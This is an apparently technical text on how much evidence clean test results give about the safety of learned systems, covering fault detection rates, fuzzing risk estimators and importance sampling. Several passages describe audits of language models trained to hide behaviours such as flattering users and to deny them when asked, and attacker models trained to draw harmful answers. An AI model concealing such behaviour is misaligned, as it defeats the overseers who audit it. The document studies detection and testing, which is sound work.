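Testability is the chance that a single drive reveals a fault if the system has any. If the probability of no faults (P) is 10% before testing, 3,000 clean drives raise it to 69% when testability is one in 1,000, but only to 10.3% when testability is one in 100,000.

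Bertolino and Strigini show that it can be dangerous to build programs that fail readily when they contain a fault, even though passing tests is then stronger evidence that they have none. Suppose two controllers each have a 1% chance of being faultless, and both pass 3,000 drives. If the first has a fault, it fails on one drive in 1,000, and if the second has one, it fails on one in 100,000. The first is now more likely to be faultless, at 17% compared with 1%. But its expected failure rate is about one in 1,200 drives, while the second's is about one in 101,000. A large learned system is very unlikely to be faultless, so the second kind of controller is usually preferable.

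The safer course is to make faults easier to see in testing without making them more harmful in use. Bertolino and Strigini recommend checking a program's internal values during tests, because these may reveal an error even when the output happens to be right. The company could flag any moment when the controller brakes too weakly for the measured gap, even in drives that avoid a crash only because the car ahead sped up.

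### Kaur's measure of evidence

Few learned systems are perfectly safe, so a thorough search may find harm even in an acceptable one. Kaur therefore uses two rates. One, q₁, is the probability that a single trial of the procedure produces harm if the system is unsafe. The other, q₀, is the same probability if the system is acceptable. After n independent clean trials,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

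Kaur expresses the result in bits of evidence, each of which halves the odds that the system is unsafe. Kaur wrote the analysis alone at a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, but it is mostly short algebra, and recalculation confirms its main figures.

| Procedure | Chance of harm per trial, unsafe system | Chance of harm per trial, acceptable system | Evidence from a clean result | Chance that the system is unsafe, if it was 20% before |
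|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 bits | 16.2% |
| One adaptive campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 2.7% |
| One adaptive campaign | 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 14.3% |
| One adaptive campaign | 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 20% |

*The rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.*

All three campaigns break an unsafe system 90% of the time, yet a clean result from them ranges from fairly strong evidence of safety to none. A developer who reports only how often an attack succeeds against unsafe systems leaves out how often it succeeds against safe ones, which readers also need to know. A campaign that separates safe systems from unsafe ones is very efficient. Matching one campaign with rates of 90% and 10% would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at the rates in the table.

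Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, so the company's 3,000 adaptive drives are a single trial.

Kaur calculates the failure rate below which a clean result on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence of safety. The calculation assumes that an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one. If the unsafe system fails at rate p, the benchmark needs about 1.39/p prompts for a clean result to halve the odds that a system is unsafe. That is 138 prompts for a rate of 1%, 1,386 for 0.1% and 13,862 for 0.01%. A clean result on 520 prompts can therefore halve the odds only if p is above about 0.27%. For the company's 3,000 random drives, p must be above about one in 2,200, and for 100,000 tests, above about one in 72,000.

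The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should approve release only if the odds that the system is unsafe fall to 1 to 100 or lower. If a safe system fails half as often as an unsafe one, this takes 915 prompts without a failure when the unsafe system fails 1% of the time, and 92,097 when it fails 0.01% of the time. Three failed search campaigns would also be enough if each had a 90% chance of finding a fault in an unsafe system and a 10% chance in a safe one.

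These thresholds depend on which hypotheses are compared. If an acceptable system never failed, a clean benchmark would provide about twice as many bits. The choice of hypotheses matters as much as the number of prompts, and a developer can make the same result look stronger or weaker by comparing different hypotheses.

Kaur's most striking claim also needs a qualification. At a failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts does carry 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. But both results are evidence of safety, because an unsafe system would be expected to give about five harmful answers. A clean run is stronger evidence for safety than one harmful answer is against it only at failure rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

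Kaur also writes that a clean result on even a very large benchmark is almost worthless as evidence that a model can't produce some harmful output at all. That is true only when the number of prompts multiplied by the failure rate is small. If a model would produce the output on one prompt in 10,000, then testing it on 100,000 independent prompts would almost certainly reveal the failure.

### Measuring detection probability

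Engineers can learn how often a search finds faults by running it on systems known to have them. Kaur calls these systems positive controls, and writes that AI laboratories often build them but almost never report how often their searches find the faults.

Suppose the company makes 50 copies of its controller, plants a different fault in each, and runs a fresh campaign on every copy. If 40 campaigns find a violation, the estimated detection probability is 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. If a campaign on the real controller finds no violation, a 20% chance of a fault falls to between 2.4% and 7.8%.

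The number of planted faults also limits how strong the conclusion can be. If all 50 campaigns succeeded, the company could be 95% confident only that the detection probability is above 94%. For a failed search to lower the chance of a fault from 20% to 0.1%, the detection probability would have to be 99.6%, and confirming that would take about 750 planted faults, all of them found.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, ran an experiment of this kind. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, and made 24 altered copies with one flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited every model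 three times. It could query the models for predictions but could not inspect their internals, and its instructions didn't mention the planted flaws.

GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three misses were all on one model, whose flaw was the smallest of the reversals. But GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of the unaltered models. Most of the reports that failed Liu and Yang's check described real but small irregularities, and 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

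The false alarms weaken the evidence that a clean audit would provide. Suppose the three audits that missed the flaw had reported no problems. A flawed model would then get a clean report 4.2% of the time and an unaltered one 12.5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of one third. Someone who assumed that the auditor never raised false alarms would use a ratio of 0.042 instead, and would lower a 20% suspicion of a flaw to 1% when the figures support lowering it only to 7.7%. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws with no failed reports, though they knew which kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it.

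Hidden behaviour in language models is harder to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it when asked. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool, which uses another model to write varied texts for the tested model to continue.

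If an audit had these detection probabilities and no false alarms, a clean result would lower a 20% suspicion to 13.9% with conversation alone and to 9.5% with the best tool. These figures may be too favourable, because the agent had to make ten guesses every time, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often it would accuse a normal model. But a more capable investigator would probably find more of the hidden behaviours.

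Falsification researchers can use benchmark systems in which other tools have already found violations. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a method that learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, to predict each run's score. The method then runs more tests in the part of the input space where the tree predicts the lowest scores. It found violations of 33 of 37 requirements. Rival tools found violations of two of the four it missed, including the rule that a car must stay below 120 for 20 seconds. Their comparison with rival tools doesn't cover the other two, so it doesn't show whether those can be violated.

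One of the 33 requirements was that cars with adaptive cruise control must not run into each other. A sample of 2,000 random runs contained no violation, but the decision-tree method found one in each of its ten trials. Finding no violation with this method would therefore be much better evidence that none exists than finding none in 2,000 random runs. But Kundu and colleagues adjusted the number of simulations for each problem until the method succeeded with as few as possible, which nobody can do for a system whose faults are unknown. The 33 successes therefore probably overstate how well the method would do on an unfamiliar system.

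### When repeating a search adds little

Repeating a clean campaign that finds 80% of faults adds evidence only if the second campaign could find a fault that the first missed. If each campaign independently has an 80% chance of finding any given fault, both would miss it only 4% of the time, and two clean results would lower the chance of a fault from the company's 20% to 1%. If the search always finds the same four-fifths of faults and never finds the rest, the second campaign adds nothing, and the chance of a fault stays at the 5% that remained after the first.

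The available results look more like the second case. Kundu and colleagues ran their decision-tree method ten times on each requirement. It found a violation in all ten runs for 32 requirements, in five runs for one, and in none for four. In Liu and Yang's experiment, the three audits of each model either all found the planted flaw or all missed it. Liu and Yang therefore based their 95% interval for the detection probability, 80% to 99%, on 24 models rather than 72 audits.

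Running a different kind of search is more likely to help than repeating the same one. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent summaries from an automatic tool that tries out many conversations. The summaries raised the agent's detection of models that defer to mistaken users from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but lowered its detection of models with a hidden concern for animal welfare from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Running the agent both with and without the summaries would cover more behaviours than running either version twice.

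Repairs can also make a search less effective. Bertolino and Strigini point out that debugging tends to remove the most easily found faults first. Suppose a search always finds the easy half of the possible faults and finds the other half 60% of the time. Its detection probability is 80% at the start of development. Once the company has removed the easy faults, that probability falls to 60%, and a clean result lowers a 20% suspicion of a fault to 9% instead of 5%. The company should therefore measure detection probability with faults of the kind that could survive its earlier tests.

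### Whether planted faults are like natural ones

Critics of these experiments argue that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In 1996, Bertolino and Strigini thought planted faults were reasonable substitutes in small procedures, where a typical mistake affects one or two lines. They didn't trust planted faults in large programs, where many failures come from mismatches between parts and one fault can hide another.

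Planting a fault in a language model can leave clues to it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models that learned false facts from invented documents. Asking such a model whether it had any "surprising beliefs" was an effective way to find the planted fact, because similar words were unusually common in the documents. An auditor who relied on this question would find many planted facts but might miss false beliefs that a model had picked up in ordinary training.

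The bias can also be in the opposite direction. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined two published collections of altered language models and found that the planting had damaged some models' general abilities. Across 19 models from one collection, a method that reads a model's internal activity revealed the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). For an auditor using this method, the damage would make a planted fault harder to find than a natural one in a healthy model. Nineteen models are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

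Wang and colleagues propose checking that an altered model still resembles the original in its knowledge, conversation and reasoning before using it to judge an audit. They also reduce the damage by averaging the altered weights with the original ones, but moving too far back towards the original weakens the planted behaviour.

Another approach is to imitate mistakes that developers make. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) uses DeepCrime, a tool that plants faults in a network's training program or data, based on a study of real ones. The company could do something similar by removing all the wet-road drives from its training data and retraining the controller. The resulting fault would come from training, like a natural one, so it probably wouldn't carry the marks of a direct change to the weights. But *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025)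 notes that no earlier work had systematically investigated how well artificial faults in neural networks represent real ones.

Known natural faults avoid the problem of artificial clues, but they are also a biased sample. A benchmark can include a violation only if somebody has found it or built it in, so the natural faults that are hardest to find are missing.

If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, the experiments can still rule out a weak search, because a search that misses most easy faults will miss most hard ones. If a search does well, the company can calculate how far off its estimate could be before the conclusion fails. For example, if the company needs a clean result to lower the chance of a fault from 20% to below 10%, the search must have at least a 56% chance of detecting a fault if one exists. If the search found 80% of the planted faults, the conclusion holds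 as long as it finds planted faults no more than 1.4 times as often as natural ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with example conversations, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination of planting and training methods and 22.2% on the hardest, a factor of 2.3 for the same 14 behaviours.

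## Why sampling bounds do not hold for adaptive search

The company's 3,000 adaptive drives do not justify reporting a failure rate below 0.1%, as 3,000 random drives would. That limit assumes the drives are independent and come from the distribution the claim is about. An adaptive search violates both assumptions, and violating either one can make the limit false. The company might still treat the drives as random because measuring detection probability takes a lot of work.

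### Dependent tests and the wrong distribution

Suppose the company draws one drive at random from the test distribution and runs it 3,000 times in a deterministic simulator. Each run on its own is a random draw from that distribution, but the runs are not independent. If the controller fails on 1% of drives, there is a 99% chance that all 3,000 runs pass. A search that changes each drive slightly has a milder form of the same problem.

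Independent tests can still come from the wrong distribution. Suppose a tool finds after a few hundred drives that rain gives the lowest scores, and then draws 3,000 rainy drives independently. If they all pass, the 0.1% limit holds for rainy drives. But the controller may fail whenever the sun is low, which happens on 1% of all drives and never in rain. Its failure rate across all drives would then be 1%, ten times the limit.

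Changing the distribution can also make a clean result stronger. If the controller could fail only in rain, and a tenth of all drives were rainy, the same 3,000 passes would bound the overall failure rate at 0.01%. But the company would have to know that the controller never fails in dry weather.

The formula is still safe for adaptive search if every test has at least probability p of exposing a violation, whatever the earlier tests showed, where p is the failure rate. The chance of n passes is then at most (1 − p)^n. The company can't check whether its search meets this condition, because the condition concerns faults that nobody has found. Some tools that look for trouble don't meet it, including the language model that found the levitating magnet's fault less often than random testing would.

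### A search that gets stuck

An invented example shows how wrong the limit can be. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 100, all equally likely, and the system violates its specification between 62 and 63, so its failure rate is 1%. Between 60 and 65, the score slopes down towards the violations. Everywhere else, it slopes down towards harmless low points with a score of +1.

The search starts at a random input and takes 1,000 small steps, keeping a change only if it lowers the score. It finds a violation if it starts between 60 and 65. Otherwise it settles at a harmless low point, so it misses the violations 95% of the time.

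After 1,000 passes, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate. The formula should give a false limit at most 5% of the time, but here it does so 95% of the time. A thousand independent random inputs would all pass only about once in 23,000 attempts. Running the search longer doesn't help. After a million steps, the formula would give a limit of three in a million, and the search would still miss the violations 95% of the time.

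Practical tools are better at escaping from harmless low points. Simulated annealing, for example, sometimes accepts a higher score. How much this raises the chance of success depends on the shape of the score, which the company doesn't know.

### Counting campaigns instead of tests

If the search starts again from a new random input, the new campaign is independent of the old one, so the probabilities multiply across campaigns:

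probability that k campaigns all miss = 0.95^k

The probability that twenty campaigns all miss is 36%. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 campaigns, or 59,000 tests. Random testing would need only 299 tests to do the same, so the search is a poor choice here. It would be a better choice if violations were much rarer but still lay at the bottom of an equally wide slope. If only one input in 100,000 were a violation, random testing would need about 300,000 tests, and the search would still need 59,000.

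After 59 clean campaigns, a tester can be 95% confident that another campaign of the same kind has less than a 5% chance of finding a violation. This is evidence for the search claim. The tester can also be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, but only because each campaign begins with a random input, so the starting points are 59 random tests. Without further assumptions, the other 58,941 tests don't lower that 5% bound.

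For the company's single clean campaign, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 95%, so the company can say almost nothing about how often another campaign would find a failure. If it had split the same 3,000 drives into 60 campaigns of 50, and all had been clean, the limit would have been 4.9%. But that limit would apply only to 50-drive campaigns, which would probably find fewer faults than a campaign of 3,000 drives.

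The campaigns also have to be independent. If the second starts from the lowest-scoring drives of the first, or if an engineer adjusts the tool after seeing the first result, the second campaign is a continuation of the first.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Researchers have studied these problems most closely in software fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzing tool helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable. The company's staff relied mostly on experience to decide when to stop.

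Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposes a method from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. In fuzzing, each input is an insect, and its species is the behaviour it causes, such as the path it takes through the program's code. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is

number of behaviours seen exactly once / number of inputs

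Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the estimate while breaking German naval codes during the Second World War. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* simulates a simplified version of their problem, in which each message uses a three-letter key and some keys are more common than others. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new key was 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

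To see why the method works, suppose that inputs are independent and that each one shows a certain behaviour with probability p. Then

chance of seeing it exactly once in n inputs, divided by n = p(1 − p)^(n−1)

chance of missing it n times and then seeing it = p(1 − p)^n

The two lines differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare behaviour. Summed over all behaviours, the first gives the average value of the estimate, and the second gives the average chance that the next input shows a new behaviour. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n.

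Böhme applied the method to AFL, a popular fuzzer, running on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crashes and had seen 447 paths exactly once. The estimated chance of a new path was therefore 447/63.6 million, or about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was below one in a million. Böhme counts a crash as a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes the first crash can't be higher than the chance that it produces a new behaviour.

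If AFL's inputs had been random, the rule of three would have given a much lower limit on the chance of a crash, about one in 21 million after 12 hours. The Good–Turing figure is higher because it covers every new path, including any on which the program goes wrong without crashing. It is also only an estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a general guarantee for independent samples, which McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains, the error is at most

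1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 63.6 million inputs and 95% confidence, the error bound is about 0.0006, or 90 times the estimate. The actual error may be much smaller, but the bound does not establish this.

### How feedback biases the estimate

AFL is a greybox fuzzer, which means it observes which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, AFL saves it and modifies it to make more inputs. The inputs are therefore not random, and the chance of seeing a given behaviour changes during the campaign. Researchers call this adaptive bias. The derivation above fails because it requires p to stay the same.

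Suppose a program checks four bytes of a file in order, stops at the first wrong one, and crashes if all four are right. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random fuzzer causes a crash about once in 4.3 billion inputs. A greybox fuzzer starts with four wrong bytes and makes each new input by changing one byte, chosen at random, to a random value. It gets the first byte right about once in 1,024 inputs. The program then reaches new code, so the fuzzer saves that input and makes later inputs by changing it. On average, the fuzzer has three correct bytes after 3,072 inputs and causes a crash after 4,096.

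Shortly after the fuzzer gets the third byte right, the program has taken four different paths, each several times. No path has occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of something new is zero. The true chance that the next input causes a crash is one in 1,024. If the inputs had been random, a behaviour that common would have had a 95% chance of appearing in the first 3,072. Here the crash couldn't appear early on, because the fuzzer was still working on the other bytes.

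Böhme's 2018 results were fairly encouraging about this bias. In experiments on six programs, estimates became more accurate as campaigns went on, because a fuzzer that finds less new code also changes its behaviour less. But some early predictions were badly wrong. Ten minutes into a campaign, the method predicted that AFL would reach 71.7% of the image library's code within the next five minutes, but it reached 83.3%.

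In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for random inputs systematically and substantially underestimate the risk that remains in a greybox campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach that level.

### Newer work on dependence and feedback

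Even with random inputs, the Good–Turing estimate can go wrong if one run shows many behaviours at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a fuzzer counts blocks of code instead of whole paths. After 99 runs, it has seen four blocks exactly once. The next run enters a rarely used part of the program and executes about 1,000 new blocks, so the estimate jumps to 1,021/100, or about 10, which is impossible for a probability.

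Their solution is to count the runs that contain at least one block seen only once. The example has three such runs, so the estimate is 3%. Lee and Böhme tested this on eight programs with random inputs, running each campaign for 24 hours and using a further 24 hours to measure how often new code appeared. The new estimate's median error was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. For the database program SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell to one in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The new estimate reached that level after 7 minutes and the Good–Turing estimate after almost 6 hours.

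They then turned coverage feedback on and compared three estimators designed for greybox campaigns. "Reset" counts only the blocks seen once since the fuzzer last saved an input. "Mean Local" makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer uses each input. The third is Mean Local with Lee and Böhme's way of counting.

| Estimator | Typical error | Range across the eight programs |
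|---|---|---|
| Reset | 2,600 times too low | 100 to 195,000 times too low |
| Mean Local | 70 times too high | 13 to 740 times too high |
| Mean Local, counting runs | 33 times too high | 2 to 680 times too high |

*Errors in the estimated chance of reaching new code, averaged on a logarithmic scale.*

An estimate that is 33 times too high wastes computing time, but one that is 2,600 times too low could lead an engineer to stop searching while the risk is still large. Lee and Böhme's method is therefore the best of the three, although its accuracy varies too much between programs for an engineer to correct its estimates by dividing by 33.

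Another proposal is to wait until the bias has faded. Some researchers think this has happened once the number of behaviours seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. In February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues published a plan to test this idea in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, before they had any results. They will run fuzzers with and without feedback on the same programs and check whether the two estimates of total reachable code agree at that point. They will also generate artificial programs in which they know exactly how much code a fuzzer can reach.

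The four-byte program shows that the rule does not always hold. Shortly before the crash, the fuzzer has seen no path exactly once and none exactly twice, so the two counts are equal. Attanayake and colleagues acknowledge that people can construct such exceptions. Their experiments should help show whether the rule works for ordinary programs.

Even a correct estimate would apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Böhme gives the example of a phone app that fails only when the battery is low. If the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, its estimate doesn't cover that fault. The estimate therefore describes what this fuzzer, or an attacker with a similar one, would find next, not how often users will meet a failure.

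### Learned systems have no agreed list of behaviours

The lessons about dependence, distributions and campaigns apply directly to learned systems. The Good–Turing estimate is harder to apply, because someone first has to decide what counts as a new behaviour. In ordinary software, testers can count each new block or path that runs. But a typical neural network carries out the same sequence of calculations for every input of a given size, so a single run may execute all of its code.

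The company could sort drives by what happens in them, but the estimated chance of seeing a new type would then depend on how finely it sorted, even with the same drives and controller. Suppose it sorted the random version of its 3,000 drives. With five broad types, each would probably occur many times, and the estimate would be zero. If drives with different speeds counted as separate types, all 3,000 would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. With types based on weather, road and manoeuvre, 40 might occur only once, for an estimate of 1.3%.

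Counting only failures makes the problem smaller. Li and colleagues did this for AI coding agents and compared their method with simple Good–Turing estimates. Their count depended on the AI model that sorted the failures, and a model that sorted them more finely would have found more new kinds. Their method also assumes that sessions are drawn independently from one distribution, so it doesn't cover a search that chooses each session based on the last.

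### An attacker whose tests became more alike

A greybox fuzzer tends to get better at reaching new behaviour during a campaign. A search that learns from success can also concentrate on a few approaches that work. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this in a language model trained to write prompts that draw harmful answers from another model. The attacker was trained only for success. In each of 12 rounds, Tava trained the attacker twice and then trained the defending model to refuse the prompts that had worked.

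To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests and calculated how much the eight differed from one another. In three runs, diversity after 12 rounds was 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's. Meanwhile, the share of requests for which the first prompt succeeded against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

Length may explain some of the loss, because the prompts grew longer, and longer prompts tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, diversity was 68% to 72% of its starting level. Tava also decided to end training after seeing intermediate results, which could exaggerate the loss. All three runs used the same 26 requests, and no person checked how different the prompts really were. The evidence that diversity fell somewhat is fairly good, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

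The attackers wrote 110,592 prompts during training, but in only three runs, and those runs ended differently. At the end of one run, a single type of prompt accounted for 79% of the successes. In another, the most common type accounted for 32%. Any prediction of which weaknesses a fourth run would exploit is therefore based on three observations.

Tava's attackers were succeeding, so none of these runs produced a clean result. Under this method, an attacker that failed every time would have had nothing to learn from and wouldn't have narrowed its range of prompts in the same way. A clean result can mislead when a developer trains an attacker against older models and then uses it to test a new one. If the new model has learned to refuse the type of prompt the attacker uses most, 10,000 failed attempts may provide little more evidence about the other types than 100 would.

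## Guarantees that survive adaptive search

The company can search adaptively and still report a valid limit on the failure rate only if it also draws some of its tests at random, assumes that the score behaves predictably between tested inputs, or relies on the skill of whoever chooses the tests. Random draws are the only option that requires no assumption about the controller or the searcher.

### Mixing in random tests

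Suppose the company flips a weighted coin before each test. With probability s, it draws a fresh drive at random from the test distribution. Otherwise, the search tool chooses the drive by any rule at all. If the failure rate is p, a random draw exposes a violation with probability p, so whatever the earlier tests showed,

chance that the next test finds a violation ≥ s × p

The chance that the next test passes is therefore at most 1 − sp at every step, so the zero-failure formula holds as an upper limit, with sp in place of p:

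probability that n tests all pass ≤ (1 − sp)^n

For n = 10,000 and s = 0.3, setting the right-hand side to 5% gives p ≈ 0.1%. If none of the 10,000 tests finds a failure, the company can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

Running only 3,000 random drives would give the same limit, because about 30% of the 10,000 tests are random draws. The other 7,000 drives don't lower the limit, since the formula allows for all of them being useless, but they can't make it false either. Even the search that got stuck at harmless low points would have missed the violations less than 5% of the time, instead of 95%, if 30% of its tests had been random.

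The guarantee holds only if the company fixes s and n in advance, leaves the controller unchanged, and never skips a random draw because the search seems close to finding something. An engineer can check these conditions from a log. The limit applies only to the distribution of the random draws.

The random draws slow the search down modestly. If 30% of tests are random, a tool that needs 300 tests of its own choosing to find a fault will need about 430 tests in total. Some tools already include random tests. Peltomäki and Porres's tool is one of them, so its users could calculate a limit of this kind after a campaign that finds no faults.

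### Weighting the results of a biased search

Importance sampling is a way to estimate the failure rate from tests that deliberately favour dangerous inputs. Let f(x) be the probability of input x under the test distribution and g(x) the probability that the search picks it. Each violation then counts with the weight f(x)/g(x):

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of f(x)/g(x) over all tests that found a violation

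Suppose it rains on 1% of drives in the test distribution, but the company makes half of its 1,000 test drives rainy. Each violation in rain has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 20 of the rainy drives violate the distance rule and none of the dry ones do, the estimated violation rate is 20 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.04%. At that rate, random testing would find about one violation in every 2,500 drives.

On average, the estimate equals the true failure rate if the search has some chance of picking every input that causes a violation. The company also has to know g(x), whereas the mixing bound requires only s. Many falsification tools can't supply g(x) because they choose the next test by a fixed rule or a complicated calculation.

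Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, applied importance sampling to learned controllers. One controller kept a simulated humanoid standing and fell about once in 110,000 runs. Its training had taken fewer than 300,000 runs, and random testing would have needed more than that for a 95% chance of seeing one fall. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict failures from the records of earlier, weaker versions of the controller, which fell more often. They typically found a fall in 33 runs when they searched where the network predicted failures. They needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three.

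They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the tests couldn't show which was best. The weighted method picked a version that was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

These savings depend on the final controller failing in similar ways to its predecessors. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against millions of random runs, but a company would be using importance sampling to avoid doing those runs. The researchers acknowledge that if the network underestimates the danger of some inputs, a limited number of tests will often give an estimate that is too low.

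### When the search misses a whole region

If no test finds a violation, the sum in the formula is empty and the estimate is zero. The weighted results don't vary either, so the usual margin of error is also zero, as with the Wald interval. This can show at most that there are no violations in the areas searched.

An estimate can be badly wrong even when the search finds many violations. Suppose x describes the slope of the road, with positive values for downhill, and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The controller violates the distance rule when x is above 4 or below −3, which happens on 0.138% of drives. The search has found the downhill failures, so it draws its tests from a bell curve centred on 4.

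About half of the search's 10,000 tests find violations. The weighted estimate of the failure rate is about 0.0032%, with a 95% margin of error of only about 4% of that figure, but the true rate is 44 times higher. Each test has about a one in 800 billion chance of trying a slope below −3, so the results show no sign of the uphill failures.

If the company repairs the downhill fault and repeats the search, it will find no violations and estimate a failure rate of zero, although the true rate will still be 0.135%. A set of 3,000 ordinary random drives would have had a 98% chance of exposing the remaining fault.

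Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this pattern gets worse as failures become rarer. The true error of the estimate grows exponentially, while the error a user would calculate from the results stays moderate with high probability. They also tested common methods on a two-dimensional problem with two separate areas of failure. One method searched with a single bell curve and found only one area. Its estimate was about 50% too low, although its calculated error was usually under 5%. A version with two bell curves did well, but a user would have to know that two were enough.

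Mixing in random tests solves this problem too. If 30% of the 10,000 slope tests are random draws, about four of them will fall below −3. No violation can then have a weight above 1/0.3, or 3.3, and those four have almost exactly that weight, so they add the missing 0.135% to the estimate. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest running random tests alongside the weighted method and using the estimate from the random tests if they find at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. If the random tests find no failures, however, the rule uses the weighted estimate, which may be far too low. A company in that position should also report the upper limit from its random tests.

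Newer searches have the same weakness. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) treats a search guided by a generative model as importance sampling, to find failures faster. The paper proves that the guidance raises the chance of finding a failure only if the guiding score ranks failures above other runs. If the score ranked them lower, the search would be less likely than random testing to find a failure, so finding none would be weaker evidence of safety.

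### A certificate that assumes worse conditions are always worse

Arief and colleagues propose a method that gives an upper limit on the failure rate without random draws from the test distribution. It assumes what they call orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if the controller fails on some input, it also fails on every input that is more extreme in all respects.

Suppose the inputs are how hard the lead car brakes and how wet the road is. If the controller passes a test with braking of 6 metres per second squared and a wetness of 0.5, the assumption implies that it also passes every drive with gentler braking on a drier road. Each passed test therefore clears a rectangle of milder inputs. The method trains a neural network to mark out a region that contains every input not yet cleared, then uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region. Since all the failures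 must lie inside the region, its probability is an upper limit on the probability of failure.

In a driving example from Arief and colleagues, one car follows another for 60 seconds while the lead car changes its acceleration at random 15 times. Ordinary random testing found no crashes in 10,000 runs. The researchers estimate that checking whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million would take about 400 seconds with their method and 3.7 months with random testing.

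But the assumption is very strong. If it held exactly, passing a single test with the hardest braking on the wettest road would prove the controller safe everywhere. The three-neuron controller that fails only when the lead car brakes at about 4.01 metres per second squared violates it. That controller would pass a test at 8 metres per second squared, and the assumption would then wrongly imply that it was safe at 4.01. Arief and colleagues describe their own driving example as only close to monotone, so their proof doesn't strictly apply even there. An engineer might accept the assumption for a simple braking system, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for a large network.

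### Predicting the score between tests

A less demanding assumption is that similar inputs have similar scores. This makes it possible to fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the scores of untested inputs. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction as a bell curve that is narrow near tested inputs and wider further away. The predictions depend on which inputs were tested and what they scored, not on how the search chose those inputs, so adaptive choice does not invalidate them if the model is right.

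Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, use surrogates to estimate how much of the input space might still contain violations. Their method works as follows:

1. It runs some tests spread across a region, then more where a low score seems likely, and fits a Gaussian process to the results.
2. If even a pessimistic prediction of the lowest score in the region is above zero, it labels the region safe. If even an optimistic prediction of the highest score is below zero, it labels the region violating.
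3. Otherwise, it cuts the region in two and repeats the process on each half.
4. It keeps testing the labelled regions occasionally and withdraws a label if new results contradict it.

The process ends when the tests run out or no region is left to divide. The surrogates then estimate the share of the input space that violates the specification. This share is the failure rate for inputs drawn uniformly from the space.

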